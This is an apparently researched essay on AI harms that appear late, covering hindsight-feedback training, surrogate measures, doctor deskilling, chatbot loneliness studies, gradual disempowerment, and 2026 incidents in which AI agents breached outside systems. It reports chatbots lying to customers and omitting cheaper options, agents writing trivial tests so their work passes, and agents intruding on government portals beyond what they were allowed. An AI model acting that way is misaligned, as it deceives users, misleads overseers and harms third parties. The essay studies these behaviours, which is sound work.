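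Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it may not be enough. Someone who enjoys flattery could stay satisfied for months while making worse decisions. Ratings that take months to collect would also arrive after the model's release.

### Rating a purchase before and after it arrives

A rating given straight after a conversation is partly a forecast. A customer who has just consulted a shop's chatbot doesn't yet know whether the television will suit her, so she rates the service by what she expects, which the chatbot has influenced. Many developers train chatbots on such ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the Princeton University paper *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this training rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

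They distinguish two ways to value an interaction. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s),$$

where $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as the television having a certain feature, and $U(s)$ is how well the customer would then fare. $b(s)$ is the probability she gives that state after the conversation. $p(s)$ is the probability given by a world model that hasn't seen the conversation. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing her beliefs, but false claims don't change $p(s)$.

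In the experiments, a customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought something that didn't meet her requirement got −1. If the product did meet it, her utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 and she paid $1,860, her utility was 0.77.

In one conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that two of them did. Suppose she is 95% confident that this is true and buys the cheaper of the two.

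| The chatbot's answer | Her choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two have 8K (false) | Buys one | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 | −1 |
| None has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value rewards the chatbot for lying, so RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) trains on the hindsight value, which rewards it for telling the truth. A world model simulates the outcome of the customer's decision, and the rater sees the simulated outcome before she gives her rating. A chatbot trained this way told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K.

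### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues used two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, was used as the customer and the rater, and in the main tests also as the world model. Each scenario had three products with eight features each, and only the chatbot could see the features. The simulated customer consulted two shops, made a decision in each and chose the shop with the better service.

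The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training. In one version, the customer compared the shops right after deciding. In the other, she first learned whether the product she had bought met her requirement. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight because she learned nothing about the products she didn't buy.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are two common training methods. With PPO the chatbot keeps producing new answers for scoring, while with DPO it learns directly from the recorded comparisons.

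| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet they gave the service nearly the highest possible rating. Hindsight improved utility greatly, even when the small model simulated the outcomes. But a utility of 0.18 is still modest, since a customer who never buys anything gets 0.

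Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern. Hindsight training also improved results on some tests unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Half of the participants consulted a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half consulted one trained with hindsight. They decided whether to buy, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

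| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows what a company would see in an A/B test based on immediate ratings. A difference of 0.05 could easily arise by chance in groups of this size, so the company would conclude that the chatbots were equally good.

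The study shows that early ratings can hide a bad outcome, but this outcome was easy to reveal. Participants learned within minutes whether a product had a feature that was already in the shop's records. Their requirements were invented, and the chatbots' answers were prepared in advance. It would be much harder to simulate accurately how a year of flattering advice affects someone's friendships. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complicated, multi-stage processes.

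Their mathematics also shows why late harms need long simulations. If an accurate simulation stops after $N$ steps, the error in comparing two systems can be as large as $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible difference in return, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 36% of the largest possible difference after 100 steps, and it takes about 460 steps to reduce it to 1%.

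Partial hindsight also allows a different kind of deception. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her the $950 model was the only choice. She got what she needed but paid $180 too much. Because she learned only about the dishwasher she had bought, she couldn't mark the chatbot down for omitting the cheaper one. The lender in the earlier example similarly lacks evidence about the applicants it refuses.

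### Should the rater see the outcome?

MONA, the training method that scores each step by an overseer's forecast, excludes the hindsight feedback that RLHS recommends. In a direct reply to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues describe sycophancy as a single-step problem and warn that hindsight feedback can bring back reward hacking over several steps, citing their test with simulated loan decisions. For future systems much more capable than people, they would rather keep outcomes out of the ratings and find other ways to help overseers judge single steps.

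The disagreement is easier to see with three of the cases discussed so far.

| What the system does | Rating without the outcome | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a television has 8K when it doesn't | High if the customer believes it | Low |
| Writes trivial tests, which its own useless program will pass | Slightly lower than for thorough tests | High, because every test passes |
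| Deletes an old access key that the weekly backup needs | High unless the overseer knows about the backup | Low only if the simulation includes the backup |

Hindsight corrects the rater in the first case, because the television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot does next, but misleads her in the second, because the test results do. In the third case, both methods work only if somebody knew about the backup.

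A chatbot can exploit an error in the world model even if it didn't cause the error. If the world model wrongly predicts that extended warranties nearly always pay off, training will reward the chatbot for persuading customers to buy them. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do little damage because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no reason to distort them. They are right about distortion, but their argument doesn't rule out this kind of exploitation.

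Hindsight is probably the better choice when a single answer causes the harm, the outcome is quick to observe or simple to simulate, and the system has little influence over how anyone measures it. Product advice meets these conditions. Approval without outcomes suits an agent that works through many steps and can affect its own evaluation, such as a coding agent that writes its own tests, provided that the overseer understands each step. Neither method will help if the overseer can't foresee the harm and no simulation extends far enough to include it.

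The published experiments don't show how to weigh these risks in a system that both advises people and acts for them. Each team chose a setting that exposes the weakness of the other's method. Liang and colleagues used customers who couldn't check what they were told, and Farquhar and colleagues used tasks in which a later step could exploit the reward.

A developer could also use outcomes to train the overseer instead of the agent. The overseer would study how earlier decisions turned out and then rate new ones without seeing their results. This should improve her forecasts, and the agent would gain nothing from the result of any particular action. But if some of the earlier successes were undetected hacks, she would learn to approve of hacks, and the problem could return, though more slowly.

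### When the early measure improves and the outcome gets worse

Researchers in other fields have long had to make decisions before the outcomes they care about can be observed. In place of those outcomes they use surrogate measures, which are measurements available earlier. A cancer researcher may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe, and an education researcher may use test scores in place of adult earnings.

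The best-known warning comes from medicine. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, researchers randomly assigned patients to such drugs or a placebo. They chose patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the early measure had improved in all of them. Two of the drugs nevertheless increased deaths compared with the placebo, and the researchers stopped giving them before the trial was due to end. The irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that counting those beats did not reveal.

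A similar reversal happened at Facebook, which gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality rules, such as those against clickbait. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

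Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

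This is good evidence about typical changes to websites but weaker evidence about slow harm. Two months is much shorter than the two years Facebook waited. Companies also run few long experiments and tend to stop the ones that start badly, so the record of late effects is incomplete. And the outcomes are mostly the companies' own, such as whether people keep using the product, which people can do every day even if it is bad for them.

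Even a 5% error rate affects many decisions. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year. At Netflix's rate, one of these platforms would change about 500 of those decisions if it waited two months.

### Combining several early signs

One early measure rarely captures everything that leads to a late outcome, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a single prediction of that outcome. The method needs experimental data that include the early measures but not the late outcome, and older records that include both but don't show who received the treatment.

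Suppose a hospital wants to know whether AI-made rosters drive nurses to resign within a year, but it can't wait a year to find out. It gives the new rosters to half of its nurses, chosen at random, and records everyone's sick days and overtime for two months. Records from other hospitals show that each extra sick day goes with a resignation rate 2 percentage points higher, and every ten extra hours of overtime with a rate 1.5 points higher. If nurses with the new rosters take half a day more sick leave and work six more hours of overtime, the predicted effect is

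$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1.9 \text{ percentage points},$$

or 19 more resignations per 1,000 nurses. More generally, the records supply a function $\mu(S)$ that predicts the outcome from the early measures $S$. This prediction is the surrogate index, and the estimated effect is

$$\text{average of } \mu(S) \text{ with the treatment} - \text{average of } \mu(S) \text{ without it}.$$

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once we know a nurse's early measures, knowing which roster she had doesn't help us predict whether she will resign. In symbols, this is $Y \perp W \mid S$, where $Y$ is the late outcome, $W$ the treatment and $S$ the early measures. The assumption fails if the new rosters also separate colleagues who like working together, and some nurses resign over that without first taking more sick leave. The heart drugs violated it in the same way, by affecting survival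 through a route that the early measure missed.

Earlier evidence can also mislead when the early measures capture every route from the roster to resignations. A long commute might lead nurses both to take more sick days and to resign more often. The old records would then exaggerate how much an extra sick day caused by the roster raises the chance of resignation. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such common causes leads to overestimates of late effects.

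The method also assumes comparability, meaning that the early measures predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a job-training experiment in Guatemala analysed with employment records from Mexico. In the hospital's case, the old records might come from years when nurses had few other jobs to go to. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers can't test these assumptions with the two sets of data, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

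Researchers tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had been followed for nine years. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using the relationship between early and later employment at three other sites, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict an effect close to Riverside's actual effect over nine years. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was 35% smaller than with the real outcomes. Matching that precision with the real outcomes would have required about 2.4 times as many participants.

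This is an impressive result in favourable conditions. The sites ran the same programme in the same state, and early employment is an unusually direct sign of later employment. Athey and colleagues could also check estimates from different lengths of early data against the true answer, but someone using the method for a real decision has to choose the length beforehand. They suggest building a library of indices that have predicted late outcomes in several studies, with the California result as one entry.

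The smaller standard error can also create false confidence, because it reflects chance variation but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, in which researchers compared the true effects with estimates from a range of methods that didn't use the experiment's random assignment. Many estimates were biased, and some had the wrong sign.

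### When a system optimises the surrogate

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that surrogacy and comparability both require a stable relationship between early and late outcomes. Optimising a system to improve the early measure can change that relationship.

Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Suppose past advertisements were informative, and one click in ten led to a purchase. If a new informative advertisement attracts 50 more clicks, it will lead to about five more purchases, as predicted. A clickbait advertisement might attract 300 more clicks from people with no interest in the product. The advertiser would then predict 30 more purchases based on the past rate, but there would be none.

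The error becomes much more likely when a program searches for the best score. Suppose it tries 1,000 advertisements, of which ten are clickbait. For an advertisement picked at random, the prediction is right 99% of the time. But the program picks the one with the highest predicted sales, which will be clickbait. A company could test its index thoroughly on randomly chosen advertisements, find it 99% reliable, and still be wrong about the one it uses.

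For the same reason, we can infer little from the 95% agreement at Netflix about an AI system trained to improve the two-week figures. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may well have been a reasonable measure of quality before the company trained a model on it. In the shopping experiment, training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect ratings but a utility of −0.71.

People also game measures. One workshop participant described a company that finds users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but will no longer predict activity on day 60.

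Using several measures makes this harder. Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the advertiser's website, since clickbait may bring visitors who leave at once. But a system optimised for both measures could learn to keep people on the site without selling them anything. A developer can instead keep one measure out of training and use it only as a check. This gives more independent evidence, but the measure gradually becomes less useful if the developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on it.

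Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Even a few long experiments can show whether an early measure still predicts the late outcome, and the researchers recommend running some just to check this. The checks have to involve the same kind of change the measure will be used to evaluate, because an index learned from experiments with notifications may be misleading about changes to a ranking algorithm. Short experiments also include too many of the most active users and may miss people who rarely use the product.

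Long experiments are especially difficult for AI products because the products keep changing. GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT after about six months, so an experiment as long as Facebook's would cover about four models at that rate. It could show that people who used the whole series were worse off than those who didn't, but not which model caused the harm.

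## How can harms be noticed that build up in people and institutions?

Some harms would be hard to trace even if a company kept the same model for years, because they build up in the people and institutions that use it. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system draw up its rosters for five years. Every roster may be good, but the employees who used to do this work may retire or get out of practice, leaving nobody who can take over if the system fails. The system's trajectories would not reveal this harm, because the change is in the staff.

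Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) warn in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that even systems making low-stakes decisions can do lasting damage, because actions that seem unimportant individually can add up. They mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each landlord who follows its advice sees a plausible price for her own flats, but the harm comes from thousands of landlords following it.

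AI can also change people's habits. Chan and colleagues point to recommendation systems that companies train by reinforcement learning to keep users engaged over long periods. This training rewards a system for changing what its users want or believe if that raises engagement, though each video it recommends may look ordinary.

To find these harms, an overseer has to measure people, usually many of them over a long time. Researchers have begun to do this with doctors who use AI to examine the bowel and with people who talk to chatbots.

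### Endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. This rate is a well-supported surrogate measure, since higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The tool switched on and off automatically, so it was active on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies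 after the introduction because the doctors were still getting used to the tool.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

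Nobody could have found this decline by reading individual reports. A doctor who misses an adenoma doesn't know it, and her report looks the same as one for a healthy patient. She would also have had trouble noticing the change in her own figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

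colonoscopies in each period. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, that is about 820 before and 820 after. The average doctor in the study did 42 in the first three months, so she would need about five years of records on each side. Together, the 19 doctors came close to the required number in three months. Detecting a fall of a single point would take about 32,000 colonoscopies in each period.

The study's main weakness is that all four centres adopted the tool at about the same time, so there were no similar centres without it for comparison. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload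 may have affected the result.

The patients also differed between the two periods. More of them were men in the second period, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably still matter, and points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as we would expect if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

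It is also unclear how much the decline would harm patients. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A plausible mechanism is that doctors wait for AI to point things out. This may be why, in an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI.

### No clear decline in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and didn't find it. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure Norway's national endoscopy register already used.

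| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the result doesn't rule out a lasting decline nearly as large as the Polish one. For the less experienced doctors, the third phase came on average 17 months after the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the third phase.

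The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, both results could be right, and doctors would perform worst just after the AI they normally use breaks down.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool arrived. That study has a similar problem, because it lasted long enough for the doctors to improve for other reasons.

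There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two co-authors say their study was meant to generate hypotheses. Their reply is printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

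### Four weeks with a chatbot

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use.

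Random assignment allows firm conclusions only about differences between the versions. The clearest difference was in how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. People who could choose their own topic also talked longer than the others.

Voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, by an estimated 0.03 to 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale and 0.07 to 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 dependence scale. But these estimates adjust for how long each person talked, which depended partly on the version they had. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them lonelier, the adjusted estimates leave out that harm. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among the heaviest users.

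Other results are only correlations. People who talked longer each day ended up lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their earlier scores. But nobody assigned them to talk longer, and someone who falls out with a friend in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot longer for that reason.

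Across all versions, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The trial also provides little evidence about heavy use, since participants talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum. Before the trial, 47% already used ChatGPT in text form at least a few times a week, so many participants had no chatbot-free baseline.

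A smaller trial did include people who didn't use a chatbot. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games proved to have been more habit-forming than the companion.

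With about 90 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an effect on loneliness. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, it would need about 1,570 people in each group. An effect that small might not matter much to any one user, but it could make a lot of people lonelier if hundreds of millions use the product.

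The longer study had no such comparison group. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with other people. Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction relies on assumptions about the people who dropped out, whose well-being at that point is unknown.

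The three-week trial found no overall harm, while the year-long survey found an association with harm. An AI companion may take more than three weeks to affect someone's friendships, or the people who kept using one may have been those whose friendships were already failing. A year-long randomised trial could distinguish between these explanations, but researchers would have to persuade people to use a companion, or avoid one, for the whole year.

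### From lost skills to a catastrophe

Some researchers think gradual changes like these could end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and weakened security, which interact and gradually make society less resilient. Eventually society collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

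A simplified example shows why such a risk is hard to see. Suppose an electricity company needs ten engineers who can restart its network by hand. It has 30 when AI takes over the work, and it loses two a year without replacing them. For ten years it still has enough engineers, so a failure of the AI system would cause only a short power cut. In the eleventh year the number falls to eight, and the same failure would leave a region without electricity for weeks. The record of power cuts would contain no sign of this risk, but counting the engineers would reveal it years earlier.

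Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that may not need a final shock at all. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more kinds of work, and organisations that refuse to use it fall behind.
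2. Companies and governments therefore depend less on human workers and on the taxes those workers pay.
3. People lose bargaining power. A strike achieves little if the company doesn't need the strikers, and a government that doesn't depend on its citizens has less reason to listen to them.
4. The loss spreads from one area to another. For example, companies that run mostly on AI may use their wealth to influence laws and the media in favour of further automation.
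5. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer have the skills, income or political power to do so.

People can hand power to AI systems even if no system seeks it or deceives anyone. Chan and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, suggesting that people might delegate a whole area at once, such as tax policy, or that separate groups might each delegate a little more over time. They add that studying one decision by such a system probably won't explain the longer plan it belongs to. They also consider that power might go to the small group of people who build and control the systems.

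### Would people notice and respond?

One objection is that people notice when things get worse and adapt, as endoscopists have. Within four months of the Polish study, doctors were publishing proposals to protect trainees' skills. Some hospitals have also tried the technology and given it up. Zhou's unit at Stanford tested an AI tool for three months, got a detection rate of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it, and didn't continue.

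Both responses were possible because hospitals already measured detection rates. In most jobs, nobody keeps comparable figures on how well people work without help. A manager or a civil servant could lose the ability to judge a difficult case without any measurement showing the decline.

Van de Sande and colleagues raise a different objection, that losing practice at one task isn't necessarily harmful. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image may spend more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. They compare this to calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. This seems right for colonoscopy, where people know what those skills are, but it is less reassuring for tasks such as governing a country, where we may not find out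 which skills we needed until we have lost them.

Institutions can also respond, for example by passing laws. Chan and colleagues stress that handing power to AI systems is not inevitable and would result from human decisions. The usual reply is that each organisation benefits from its own automation, while its contribution to the overall risk is too small to worry it. An institution may also find it harder to reduce its use of AI once it relies on AI for income and advice. How convincing these objections are depends on how well governments can coordinate, which has to be judged on other evidence.

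The hardest objection to answer may be that nobody can test the claim. A supporter can say that the process is still at an early stage if people keep their influence, and a critic can blame something else if they lose some. Social media gives some idea of how long such disputes can last. Even when Facebook alone had almost three billion users, Chan and colleagues reported evidence on both sides for many of the slow harms attributed to social media, such as worse mental health and political polarisation.

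Researchers can still test individual steps. If the third step is correct, governments that come to rely less on taxing wages should become less responsive to voters. States that rely on oil revenue are a rough parallel, and many of them are undemocratic, but political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. Each step of the argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for the whole chain. The endoscopy studies provide some evidence about whether people lose skills, but none about whether they would lose political power as a result.

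### What it takes to detect a slow change

An incident-reporting system would probably miss these harms because there is no particular incident to report. Detecting them requires measuring people regularly, and several of the necessary pieces already exist in a few places.

| What detection needs | An existing example | Its main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements from before people used AI | Gastronet, Norway's national endoscopy register | Covers only endoscopy, in one country |
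| A comparison group | The Polish centres' days with and without AI | The same doctors work on both kinds of day |
| Long follow-up | The year-long survey of Character.AI users | 63% of users didn't answer the second survey |
| Data on actual use | OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab | Independent researchers need a company's cooperation |
| Indicators chosen in advance | The Norwegian trial's main measure and planned sample size | The Polish study analysed existing records and had no planned sample size |

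Gastronet comes closest to a full monitoring system. Clinics report to it as part of their normal work, and it records polyps found, inspection times, the reasons for each colonoscopy and patients' accounts. The Norwegian researchers could therefore compare doctors' results with the same doctors' earlier results. Nobody seems to run a similar system for the effects of chatbots on their users, or for how well office workers perform without AI.

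Data on actual use matter because people differ widely in how much they use AI. In the chatbot trial, participants' average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28 minutes. Researchers who know only whether somebody uses a chatbot would put the lightest and heaviest users in the same group, and the group average could hide any effect on the heaviest users.

Choosing the indicators in advance prevents researchers from finding harm, or safety, by luck. Suppose a team compares AI users with other people on 20 independent measures and AI has no effect on any of them. At the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is

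$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A company that wants to show no harm could publish only the measures that look good. If everyone agrees beforehand on one or two measures and on how large a change would require action, no one can choose the result afterwards. Fixed measures may miss a harm that nobody expected, so researchers should still look at others, but treat what they find there as a reason for a new study.

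Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that uses AI every day and records only its overall results could see steady figures for years while its doctors lose the ability to work without it. To measure performance without AI, the hospital has to schedule sessions with the AI switched off, which would also give the doctors practice. If the AI helps, patients in those sessions get slightly worse care, though a hospital could avoid this by testing doctors on simulated cases.

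Regulators could require such measurements. Chan and colleagues mention a proposal for an agency that would examine algorithms before use, as the US Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. But an examination before release can't show how several years of use affect people, so the agency would also have to track users after release.

### When nobody is left to compare with

Comparison groups become harder to find as more people use AI, and the ones that remain can be misleading. The Polish figures show how. A trial that compared only the days with and without AI in the second period would find detection rates of 25.3% and 22.4%, and conclude that AI helps by 2.9 points. Compared with the same doctors before they had the tool, the rate with AI is 3.1 points lower. The two results are related by

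$$\underbrace{25.3 - 22.4}_{\text{apparent benefit: } 2.9} = \underbrace{(25.3 - 28.4)}_{\text{change since before AI: } -3.1} + \underbrace{(28.4 - 22.4)}_{\text{decline without AI: } 6.0}.$$

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial comparing their work with and without AI will overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the good results of earlier trials. Zhou reports that across 44 such trials, detection averaged 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. She thinks it is hard to tell whether deskilling contributed to this gap without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had also been using AI. The Polish comparison over time has all the weaknesses described above, so the 3.1-point decline may have nothing to do with AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* adds that no randomised trial has yet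 shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

Outside medicine, researchers may have to compare people who use AI with the few who never have. Those few are likely to be unusual in other ways. They may be older, poorer or strongly opposed to the technology, and any of these could explain a difference in how their lives turn out.

AI use can also affect people who don't use it. If your friends spend their evenings talking to chatbots, you may become lonelier even if you never use one. A comparison between users and non-users would then show no difference, although both groups were worse off. To detect this, researchers would have to compare whole towns or schools that use AI with others that don't.

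A developer could create such a comparison by releasing a product in different regions at different times, in random order. The regions still waiting show what happens without the product. But the comparison ends when the last region gets the product. If that happens after six months, the release can't show whether the product affects nurses' resignations after a year. To study a harm that takes two years to appear, the developer would have to keep the product from some regions for at least that long, even though it might be useful to the people there.

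## What can still be done when a harm is discovered late?

Some harms will get past every monitor, forecast and comparison group, and the people responsible will learn of them weeks or years later. They may still be able to stop the harm from spreading, find its cause and compensate the victims, but they will mostly depend on preparations made beforehand. In 2026, for example, several AI companies found that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems months earlier.

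### How long discovery took in 2026

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model was experimental, for internal use only, and ran without the full safeguards of its public products. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing records of earlier training and evaluation runs. It found the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on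 23 September.

Anthropic started a similar search after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July because of suspicious transcripts, identified three incidents the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The earliest incident occurred in April.

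OpenAI kept searching and found on 29 September that its agents had also taken non-public bushfire data from a New South Wales government website in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state government after a 48-hour review and revealed the case on 2 October. The table shows how many days each stage took. Reports mix Australian and American dates, so the figures may be off by a day.

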